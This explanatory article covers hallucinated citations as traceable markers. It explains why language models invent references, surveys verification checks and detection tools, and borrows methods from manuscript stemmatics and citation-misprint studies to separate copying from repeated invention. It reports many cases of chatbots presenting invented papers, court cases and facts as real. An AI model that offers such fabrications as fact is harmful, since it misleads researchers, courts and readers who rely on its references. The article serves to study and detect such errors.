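# Hallucinated citations and fabricated facts as accidental canaries: tracing how AI-generated text spreads

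## What an accidental canary is

An accidental canary is a distinctive falsehood that nobody planted but whose later appearances help people trace a text to its source. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false content and present it as fact, which researchers call hallucination. They might invent a court decision, a scientific paper, a person or an event. Most of this content is too bland to recognise later, but some of it, such as an invented paper title, is easy to search for. When that title turns up in a new document, a reader who knows it is false has a clue to where the document's text came from. The false item itself, whether a title, a case name or a phrase, is called the marker.

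Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, came across an accidental canary early in 2026, when Google Scholar notified him that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. According to Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a work, did not lead to the preprint.

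Cabanac knew the reference was wrong because he knows what he has written. He also immediately suspected an AI system, which was a good guess but unconfirmed. A hurried author can mangle a reference by hand, and the dental researchers could also have copied it, already mangled, from somebody else's reference list. Nothing in the reference identified a model or a date, or showed whether other people had received the same false reference.

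He reported the paper in January on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research, and in March the journal corrected the reference to point to his preprint. Brett Duane, a co-author at Trinity College Dublin, told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently checked them all. He said this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that slipped in during drafting. The marker alone had made a machine origin likely, but it took his admission to confirm it.

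### Traps that people set on purpose

The name comes from espionage. In a canary trap, someone gives each suspect a slightly different version of a secret document and waits to see which version leaks. Tom Clancy coined the term in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, where the hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph and gives each of 96 numbered copies a different combination. If a newspaper quotes two or three of those paragraphs, the wording identifies the copy its reporter saw. British intelligence had long used the technique, calling it the barium meal test.

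In Canada, Elections Alberta adds security features to each copy of its voter list so that it can tell who received that copy, as its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains. In April 2026, the agency acted against the Centurion Project Ltd. for using the copy it had issued to the Republican Party of Alberta. The next day, Gordon McClure announced in Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) that staff would also check incoming petitions for the "seeded names" in that party's copy. Planted names that identify a list's recipient can therefore also help trace the data into later documents.

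Mapmakers use a simpler device, a false entry printed in every copy of a map. In the 1920s Otto Lindberg, founder of the map company General Drafting, and his assistant Ernest Alpers scrambled their initials into "Agloe" and printed it as a hamlet at a dirt-road junction in the Catskill Mountains. A rival whose map showed Agloe had presumably copied theirs. Other mapmakers add invented streets, known as trap streets, for the same purpose. A false entry can expose copying, but it cannot show which buyer's copy was the source because every copy has the same one.

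An accidental canary lacks most of what makes these traps work. First, it has no known author. Lindberg and Alpers knew Agloe was fake because they had made it up, but someone tracing a suspicious reference has to prove that it is fake and then that a machine produced it.

An accidental canary also has no known start date, because the earliest document found to contain a chatbot's invention may not be the first. A deliberately planted canary does have one. On 7 August 2008 the Slovak Hydrometeorological Institute, suspecting a commercial website of copying its data, changed its reading for the mountain Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C. The website soon showed 1 °C as well. Because the institute knew when it had created the false number, even such an ordinary reading was strong evidence of copying.

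An accidental canary is also not guaranteed to be unique. A person who sets a trap can pick a marker nobody else would think of, but a model may produce the same false title for two unrelated users (repeated invention). Elections Alberta knows who got each copy, whereas an accidental canary has no list of recipients. A chatbot's operator might be able to reconstruct something similar from its logs, but Cabanac could not, and he learned of one recipient only because that recipient published.

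### Why language models invent references

A language model without a search tool doesn't look anything up. It generates text from patterns in its training data, which models seem to encode without precisely remembering the data, as the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented case law notorious, said of ChatGPT that they "did not understand it was not a search engine".

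Naddaf and Quill examine a reference that an AI system generated during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378, on the current state and future of single-session interventions for mental health. The article does not exist, but each part of the reference is plausible. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page range fits the volume, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs begin, though it leads nowhere. Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking firm Grounded AI, calls references like this "Frankenstein" citations.

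Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument for why a model should do this even if its training data contained no mistakes. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set $V$ and an erroneous set $E$. Now make a test pile, half of it true statements and half random errors, and sort it using the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $err_{iiv}$ for the share of the pile that this procedure sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

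$$err \geq 2 \cdot err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ should be tiny for references, because wrong combinations of author, title, volume and page vastly outnumber right ones. With both terms small, roughly "twice the sorting error" remains, so a model whose probabilities cannot separate real references from fake ones will generate fake ones.

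The paper uses birthdays as its stock example because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure article that only a handful of people have cited is a similar case, although references follow more of a pattern than birthdays do.

This bound applies to the base model, before developers train it further to be useful and, among other things, to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this training because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally capable one that abstains when unsure.

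Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also offers some evidence from inside a model. It describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model declined to answer by default, unless internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed that default. When a name is familiar but the model has little else stored about the person, these features can still suppress the default, and the model then gives a plausible but false answer. The researchers induced this error by activating the "known answer" features, which made the model state that Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, plays chess. The same mechanism might explain why so many fake references carry the names of real researchers like Schleider and Cabanac, but this is speculative because the Batkin experiment did not involve citations.

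*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two more explanations for hallucination: a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and the finding that training on human ratings favours answers that people agree with. The statistical account is the most useful for tracing because it predicts that fabrications will cluster around facts that are rare in the training data.

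### What retrieval changes

Many chatbots can now search the web or a database for material to base an answer on, which is called retrieval. In principle, this should end invented references, because the model can copy a real one. But Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that retrieval works best in academic tools that search a known, bounded collection, whereas a general chatbot searches the open web.

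Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They gave each model the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliography entry for each. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, a gap that would not exist if search had fully replaced memory.

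In some entries the author, title and venue were all wrong together, as if the model had swapped in a different work. In others, only one field was wrong. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3% when a separate program fetched the publisher's record and the model only had to revise its entry against that record.

Every prompt in the test named a real paper, so the results show how well models complete a real reference, not how often they make one up. Still, they suggest that retrieval shifts the mix from wholly imaginary works towards real works with incorrect details, like Cabanac's. Those are worse markers because anybody could get a page number wrong. Retrieval also gives false references another way to spread, because a model with a search tool can find a page that contains one and repeat it.

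### What makes a good marker

Four properties determine how much a marker can prove. It has to be demonstrably false. It should be distinctive, so that nobody confuses it with something real. It should be searchable, meaning that an exact string will find it in a database or on the web. And it should be unlikely to arise twice, because otherwise two documents that share it may be unrelated. Even a distinctive marker can lack this last property, since a model may produce the same fake title whenever someone asks a certain question.

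One accidental canary is the case name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, from one of the decisions that ChatGPT invented for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. A court decision comes with a court, a date and usually a volume and page, so a lawyer can quickly show that this one is fake. The two party names form a short string that people copy exactly. China Southern is a real airline with real lawsuits, so the name is distinctive mainly because of the passenger's surname. An invented "Smith v. United Airlines" would be nearly useless. The Varghese name is less useful now that it is famous, because many pages that contain it discuss the scandal, and a model could have picked it up from them.

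A fake paper title makes a somewhat worse canary. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* gives an example from a published article, a reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials" by T. Holder and others in *Nature Communications*, 2021. An expert would probably let it pass, because a Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related topics, but a title search and a check of the journal's own pages are enough to disprove it. However, the title is short and uses only stock terms from the field, so a model could plausibly produce it twice independently.

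The other details in a fake reference help show whether two documents are connected. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) reports that models often gave inconsistent author lists when asked repeatedly about a reference they had invented, but often named the correct authors for real works. Two documents that share a fake title, the same fake co-authors and the same dead DOI are therefore much better evidence of a connection than two that share only the title.

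False claims about a person vary the most in how useful they are as markers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. A wrong birthday is nearly useless as a marker because each of those dates is the true birthday of many people, and with only 364 wrong dates to choose from, unconnected guesses will sometimes coincide. A false dissertation title is more useful. Three chatbots gave three false titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and DeepSeek's was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. A biography that credited him with that thesis would be well worth investigating.

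### Entry, onward copying and citogenesis

A marker can get into a filed or published document from an AI system's output (entry) or from an earlier document (onward copying). The dental paper is an example of entry, since its authors printed a reference that a chatbot had suggested. Naddaf and Quill mention no later paper that copied the reference from it.

Most of the evidence that researchers, courts and journalists have gathered concerns entry alone. It shows how often people publish machine output without checking it, but it is little help in tracing how falsehoods move from one document to another. Twenty papers with the same fake reference might be twenty separate entries, or one entry and nineteen copies.

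Fabricated citations can spread without AI. Tay describes a ghost reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, whoever made it up. This one had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and its supposed authors had published on roughly the same topic. Tay uses it to argue that ghost references are older than language models. They can keep spreading simply because scholars copy them from other papers' reference lists without looking up the work. Google Scholar can also make a ghost reference look somewhat more credible by creating a citation stub, a record built from those lists.

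In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe, with Wikipedia in mind, coined the word "citogenesis" for what happens when a source repeats a false claim and people then cite that source to support the claim. The invented hamlet of Agloe gained supporting evidence in a similar way decades earlier. After it appeared on the map, a nearby fishing lodge took the name. As the cartographer Frank Brown told the story, General Drafting later found Agloe on a Rand McNally map and complained, and Rand McNally answered that it had used county records, which listed a business by that name.

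A chatbot's invention can also gain an apparent source once an article prints it and a search engine indexes the article. Anyone who then checks the claim, including a model with a search tool, will find a source for it. This weakens the first property of a marker, because the claim becomes harder to prove false as it spreads. The sources' dates can then help, since a source that first appeared after the claim cannot be its origin.

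## Checking that an item is false and that an AI system invented it

Cabanac could see at a glance that the reference to his work was wrong. Anyone else has to look it up, starting with the document it appears in, because databases of references contain errors of their own. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references from computing education papers whose author lists did not seem to match the works they cited. In 229 of these, the reference in the PDF was correct and the mistake existed only in the data supplied by the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery.

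### The checks, in order

The first check is to search for the exact title in several indexes, such as Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex, because each has gaps. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of a large set of references automatically, then checked many of the others by hand. The real sources that had gone unmatched were usually not academic, or the software had misread their titles. A search can also miss a work in another language if the reference translates its title, and public indexes won't list a confidential report.

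A search result needs checking too, because Google Scholar lists citation stubs among the real records. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference to a 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect malicious changes to computer chips. Google Scholar had a record of it, and a consistent group of researchers cited it, but the article itself could not be found. Its volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect that such references might point to internal or restricted papers, though that wouldn't explain why this one names a journal.

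The second check is to open the journal issue or conference proceedings at the cited page. This is a stronger test than a title search because the table of contents is complete. A 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" in the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, an operating systems conference. Xu and colleagues went through the whole proceedings and found no such paper. Denny and colleagues looked for "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36–42 of a 2020 proceedings volume, and found that no article in that volume begins on page 36. For a court decision, the equivalent is to open the reporter, the numbered series of volumes that prints a court's decisions. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces software to help lawyers verify such citations.

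A citation with a wrong page number may still refer to a real work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 43% of the non-fabricated references from GPT-3.5, and 24% of those from GPT-4, contained substantive errors such as a wrong volume, issue or page. Checking neighbouring volumes and other journals in the field is worthwhile before concluding that the work does not exist.

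The third check is to resolve the identifier. A DOI may lead to the cited work, to a different work or nowhere. Either of the last two results is suspicious but doesn't prove that the work is invented, since the same paper cites a finding that chatbots gave the right DOI for only 16–20% of the real medical works they cited. Web links are harder to judge because real pages disappear, so the researchers looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed, but a missing copy is weaker evidence that it never did, because the archive does not save everything.

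The fourth check is to ask the named author, who may know of a restricted or badly indexed paper that searches would miss. This fails if the author is also invented or has a name too common to identify them by. Denny and colleagues found a reference that credited "Conversing with Copilot", a real paper from 2023, to three people who had not written it. Denny's team found no record of the three publishing together, and one of the names looked like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's.

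The last check is to find and date the earliest appearance of the marker. The marker may have been invented before the oldest document found was written, but that document's date can still rule out any model that did not exist by then.

Denny and colleagues set a strict standard for calling a reference hallucinated. A second reviewer repeated every search that had found nothing, and the reference also had to contain a detail the team could show to be false. An incomplete reference did not count if the details it gave were right. This standard is sensible for tracing too, because a search might fail through a fault in the index, whereas finding a different article on the cited page is direct evidence that the reference is wrong.

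### How CiteVerifier automates the search

Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier to run the title search on millions of references. It first uses a tool called GROBID to extract the references from each paper's PDF and split them into author, title, venue and year. If GROBID fails, it uses a language model instead.

The program then looks up each title in its own store of earlier results, then in the computer science index DBLP and Google Scholar, and then in an ordinary Google search, stopping as soon as it finds the title. If all of these fail, a language model reads the reference again in case the first reading garbled it. Finally, CiteVerifier scores how similar the title in the reference is to the closest title it found. In the main study, references that scored below 0.9 went to a human reviewer.

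Xu and colleagues ran the program on 2,199,409 references from 56,381 papers at eight AI and computer security conferences, and it flagged 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking each flagged reference at least twice. Of these, 1,301 were real academic works and another 490 were websites, blogs or code repositories. The remaining 739 were invalid: 136 pointed to real works but got important details wrong, and 603 could not be traced to anything. About seven in ten flags were therefore false alarms, even in a field with good indexes.

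The number of false references that the program missed is harder to estimate. It compares only titles, so it would accept "Conversing with Copilot" despite its three wrong authors. Xu and colleagues examined 400 references that the program had accepted and found nothing wrong, but a clean sample of that size is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that would be more than 16,000 misses. Xu and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound.

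A Columbia University team had far fewer false alarms in an audit of science and engineering papers. Two experts reviewed 400 of the references that the team's software had flagged and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The software checked only references with a DOI, which probably kept out most of the websites and blogs that had filled CiteVerifier's list. It therefore missed any fake reference without a DOI.

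### What current tools catch and miss

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
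|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference in this test, but it flagged about half of the sound ones. That makes it very poorly suited to screening a whole journal. Almost a third of the references in the test had problems. If only one in 1,000 did, a tool with the same rates would raise about 500 false alarms for every problem it caught. False alarms matter much less to someone tracing a single suspicious item, because they will check it by hand anyway. The test was also small, so the rates could be quite different on other documents.

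Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the false alarms to errors in extracting references from PDFs, patchy databases and incomplete records. *CiteAudit* (2026) adds that existing checkers often make mistakes when a reference departs from a clean, standard format. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* notes that CiteAudit's own checker reached 97% accuracy on generated test references but only 90% on real-world ones. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes a checker catches with the share of its flags that are right, fell from 96% on the generated references to 33% on the real-world ones.

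Tools also differ in which errors they are designed to detect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of citation checkers, includes fourteen types of bad reference, four of which are real works with wrong details. Its standard scoring counts flagging one of those four types as a success. Counting it as a false positive instead changed the rank of 16 of the 20 configurations tested. The top configuration's score fell from 0.941 to 0.668, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and bibtex-updater took first place. A result of "hallucinated" may therefore mean only that a page number is wrong, so the user has to check which kind of error the tool found.

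Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is no replacement for opening the journal. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references each, with web search switched on. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did best at 56%, by calling nearly every reference fake. Newer systems could do much better, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers reached them through an outside service that may not have activated their full search tools.

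### The phantom reference

None of these checks can show that an AI system made the reference up. For example, one fake reference collected hundreds of citations before ChatGPT existed. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, found it in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. It listed "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, published in 2000 in the *Journal of Science Communications*, volume 163, pages 51–59.

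*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Kroonenberg worked out that a reference was fake. He was surprised that his former colleague John van de Geer would write about writing, then noticed that the author's name was spelled differently. An Italian journal with nearly the same title as the one cited existed, but it had started only in 2002. The cited volume number, 163, also seemed high for a field where journals usually publish one volume a year. The second author seemed never to have published anything else. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one.

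Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management at Middlesex University, then searched the Web of Science, a citation database, and found 398 citations to it. Almost 90% came from conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those appeared in Procedia, a series of conference proceedings published by Elsevier. She read 12 of the most cited papers to see how they used the reference. Eight cited it to support a statement unrelated to writing. Three listed it as a reference without mentioning it in the text, and one did not contain it at all, although the database had recorded a citation.

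The phantom's position in the reference lists gave away its origin. In nine of the 12 papers, it came first or last, as if someone had left it there by accident. Harzing then found a conference that still had its submission template online. The template included the Elsevier reference as a sample for authors to replace with their own. Some evidently forgot, and a few also left in the sample entries for a book and a book chapter. Nearly 85,000 Procedia papers are in print, so fewer than one author team in 200 had to make this mistake to produce hundreds of citations.

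The template does not explain all the citations. About forty of the papers were in established journals and cited the phantom reference to support claims about semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs. Harzing guesses that numbered references made the mistake hard to spot and that a bug in typesetting software may have contributed. Two years later, in *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) counted more than 500 citations. She could read 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited it since the first study, and eight of those 11 cited it for an unrelated claim.

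Someone who found this reference in a new paper could easily blame a chatbot. The title is plausible, the journal's name is almost right, and Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* reports that the DOI now printed with it leads to a "DOI not found" page. Only the reference's earlier history shows that people made it. The year it gives can also help trace where a paper got it. Elsevier changed the year in the sample from 2000 to 2010 shortly before Harzing's first study, so a paper that cites the 2010 version probably took it from a later template, directly or through another paper.

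### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Other markers start with people and end up in a model. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus commented on PubPeer about a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The paper mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research, the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates research fraud. Magazinov found the phrase in several more papers, most with authors from Iran.

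Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the gap would join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports the same kind of scanning error in two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also gives a translation error as a second origin. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used "vegetative" in their English captions and abstracts instead of "scanning". Scanning electron microscopy is a real and very common technique.

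The translation error seems the better explanation for how the phrase got into modern papers. It accounts for the Iranian authors and for the phrase appearing exactly where an author would name a kind of microscope. It also fits the publisher MDPI's correction to one of the papers, which changed "vegetative" to "scanning". The scanning error mainly explains how the phrase could have existed in digital text decades earlier.

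Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had picked up the error by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about training data and concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages.

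This is good evidence that models have learned the phrase, but not that they put it into any particular paper. A snippet from one of the original articles is an unusually strong cue, so the test doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase when asked to write up an experiment. A recent paper might also contain the phrase because of a fresh translation error or because its authors copied an older paper. There are also signs of organised fraud. Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge matched the wastewater paper to a Telegram advertisement in Farsi that offered places on its author list. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles every week for known odd phrases, now flags this one as a possible sign of AI-generated text, which is a reasonable warning but weak proof.

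Even getting people to accept that the phrase is wrong took some effort. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used the phrase, a spokesperson said the editor understood it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Evidence for AI origin, strongest first

Large audits of the literature do not establish where any single fake came from. Badalova and Mayr point out that an audit in *The Lancet* does not rule out causes other than AI, including deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated research. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) makes the same point about the Columbia team's later audit and adds that authors' own mistakes could be responsible. Anyone tracing a fake therefore needs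 evidence about the particular document.

An admission is the best evidence available, and it is how Cabanac got his answer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports on a paper from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information that the researchers withdrew themselves and in which eleven references turned out to be AI inventions. It also reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologised for AI-generated references in a paper he had co-authored. Admissions can be unreliable, because blaming a chatbot is less damaging than confessing to deliberate fabrication, and authors may have forgotten which system they used. Even a truthful admission covers only the authors' own document, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot made up the reference or found it on a web page.

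The next kind of evidence is text left over from a chatbot. Snoswell and colleagues note that some retracted papers contain the phrase "I am an AI language model", which is hard to explain unless the text came from a chatbot. Links copied from ChatGPT can also carry a tracking tag with its name. These traces are nearly conclusive evidence that AI was used somewhere in the document, but much weaker evidence that it invented a particular reference. An author might have used a chatbot to polish the English and added a fake reference by hand. A tag on the link in the fake reference itself is much better evidence than a stray phrase elsewhere in the document.

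Several fakes in one reference list also suggest AI use, because a model can produce a whole batch in one answer. Xu and colleagues found 68 papers with two or more invalid references, including one with nine. They thought these papers were more likely to reflect AI use, but warned that they could not attribute any individual case without direct evidence. In the Columbia audit, 27 papers with at least five fakes each together accounted for more than a third of the fakes identified. However, a paper mill could produce such a list without AI, and template leftovers can also come in groups. The number matters most when the fakes are all different and all fit the paper's topic, since template leftovers would be the same in every paper.

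The date a marker first appeared is much better evidence against AI origin than for it. If the marker appeared before any capable model was available, a person or some simpler software must have created it. If it appeared later, it could still be human-made, so we need to know how many fakes people would have produced anyway. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier level was human error and stayed the same, it would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, so the same calculation would attribute only about a tenth of the later rate to human error. That audit counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier led to the wrong work and the title could not be found. A later date is therefore stronger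 evidence of AI origin for a reference that has failed several checks than for one with a slightly wrong title.

Resemblance to known model output is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, because references from before ChatGPT can show it too. Xu and colleagues saw clear signs of AI in a reference to "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, 2023. The names are generic and the journal sounds plausible, and Xu and colleagues are probably right, since the reference appeared in a 2025 paper. "Heimdallr" also looks like a chatbot's work, with its catchy name, sensible subtitle and real conference, but the paper that cited it was presented at a conference in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

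## Telling copying from repeated invention

Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers and suggest that researchers copied it from existing reference lists. That would have been the obvious explanation before chatbots, but a chatbot might have invented the reference separately for several of the authors, in which case their papers didn't get it from one another.

### Shared errors in manuscripts

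Editors of ancient texts have long faced a similar problem, because most originals are lost and only copies of copies survive. Editors compare the mistakes in manuscripts to work out which descend from which. Two scribes who copied a line correctly would agree whatever they had copied it from, so their agreement is very weak evidence of a common source. If both garbled a name in the same odd way, they probably got it from a common source. The method is usually named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German philologist.

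Only some shared mistakes are evidence of copying. Scribes often jumped from a word to the same word further down the page and left out everything in between, and two scribes could easily do this independently at the same spot. The classicist Paul Maas called an error "conjunctive" if two scribes were very unlikely to have made it independently. He called an error "separative" if a later scribe could not have repaired it by guesswork. When one manuscript has a separative error and another doesn't, the second cannot descend from the first.

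### What misprints show about citing

Scientists copy references too, and their misprints can reveal it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless and found misprints in 196 of them. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

Each distinct misprint must have started with somebody, which accounts for 45 citations. The other 151 repeated a misprint that somebody else had already made, so Simkin and Roychowdhury infer that their authors copied it. They give the first 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that those authors worked from the original. If $D$ is the number of distinct misprints and $T$ is the total, the share of citers who did not copy is

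$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

This is an upper bound, because some of the 45 probably made their misprints while copying a correct reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, also point out that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, because people who misprint a citation are less likely to have consulted the original than citers in general.

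To deal with this, the two researchers modelled how misprints spread. Each new author finds the paper in somebody else's reference list. With probability $R$ the author consults the original, and otherwise the author copies the reference from the list. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with probability $M$. After $N$ citations there should be about $D = NM$ distinct misprints. The total is larger because copyists also reproduce the old ones, and in the long run it settles at

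$$T = \frac{NM}{R + M - MR}$$

Eliminating $M$ from the two equations gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T} \cdot \frac{N-T}{N-D} \approx 0.22$$

which is almost the same as the rough estimate. But the long-run formula assumes that misprints have had plenty of time to spread. The first citation was presumably correct, so at the start there was nothing wrong to copy. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 0.17, since it takes more copying to reach 196 misprints from a standing start.

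In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the count to twelve well-known papers. Citations of these papers contained 914 misprints, of which 248 (27%) were distinct. The distinct share ranged from 12% to 58% for individual papers. Simulations that assumed the same $R$ for all twelve gave an estimate of about 18%, and the researchers conclude that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' lists.

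They originally presented this as the share of people who cite papers without reading them, which is harder to defend because somebody can read a paper and still copy its reference from a list. This hardly matters for tracing, where the aim is to find out where the text of the reference came from.

The calculation assumes that two people rarely make the same misprint independently. The original paper puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, on the grounds that there are 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. The correct number is 36, because each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. The follow-up uses a much more realistic figure of just over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, it would appear about four times among the 196 misprints by coincidence, but the most common one appeared 78 times. Without copying, 40% of the people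 who made a mistake would have had to make this same one independently.

A smaller problem is that some authors repeated their own misprint, or one from a paper they had co-authored. Counting such repeats as a single occurrence removes 39 of the 196 misprints and raises the upper bound to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. When the researchers looked up 88 of the misprinted citations in the original articles, 16 were correct there. These problems are far too small to overturn the conclusion that most of the repeats were copies.

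### Why language models break the assumption

A 40% chance of making one particular mistake is implausible for a person typing a page number, but quite possible for a language model. Two typists make their errors independently, but two people who ask the same chatbot the same question get answers drawn from the same learned probabilities, so a false title that is likely to appear in one answer is likely to appear in the other. In the editors' terms, the model is a common ancestor that never appears among the manuscripts.

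Suppose 100 unconnected people ask a model for sources on a topic, and 23 of them receive and print the same fake reference. The misprint formula would count one inventor and 22 copyists, although nobody copied anything.

How models assemble references may make such coincidences more likely. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", another "Frankenstein" citation made of real parts. A model that builds references from the best-known names and phrases in a field has a limited number to choose from, so it might well combine the same ones twice. Niimi did not repeat the question to test this.

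### How often inventions recur

The most direct evidence comes from software. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries. Models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) checked the package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models against the registries' lists.

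To find out whether the inventions recurred, the researchers randomly chose 500 prompts that had produced a fake package and ran each one ten more times. The test covered only Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The same fake name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In the other cases, about 18%, it came back in some runs but not all.

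An average would therefore be misleading. Some inventions are nearly the model's fixed answer to a prompt, while others are chance results it may never produce again. A name alone doesn't show which kind it is. Spracklen and colleagues also point out that a model set to always choose its most probable words could still produce the persistent names.

Fake names recurred much less often across different models, with 81% of the distinct names coming from just one model. But the rest matter for tracing, because two people can receive the same invention from rival products. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same set of prompts once on each of five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 2,282 invented names, 104 were invented by all five models.

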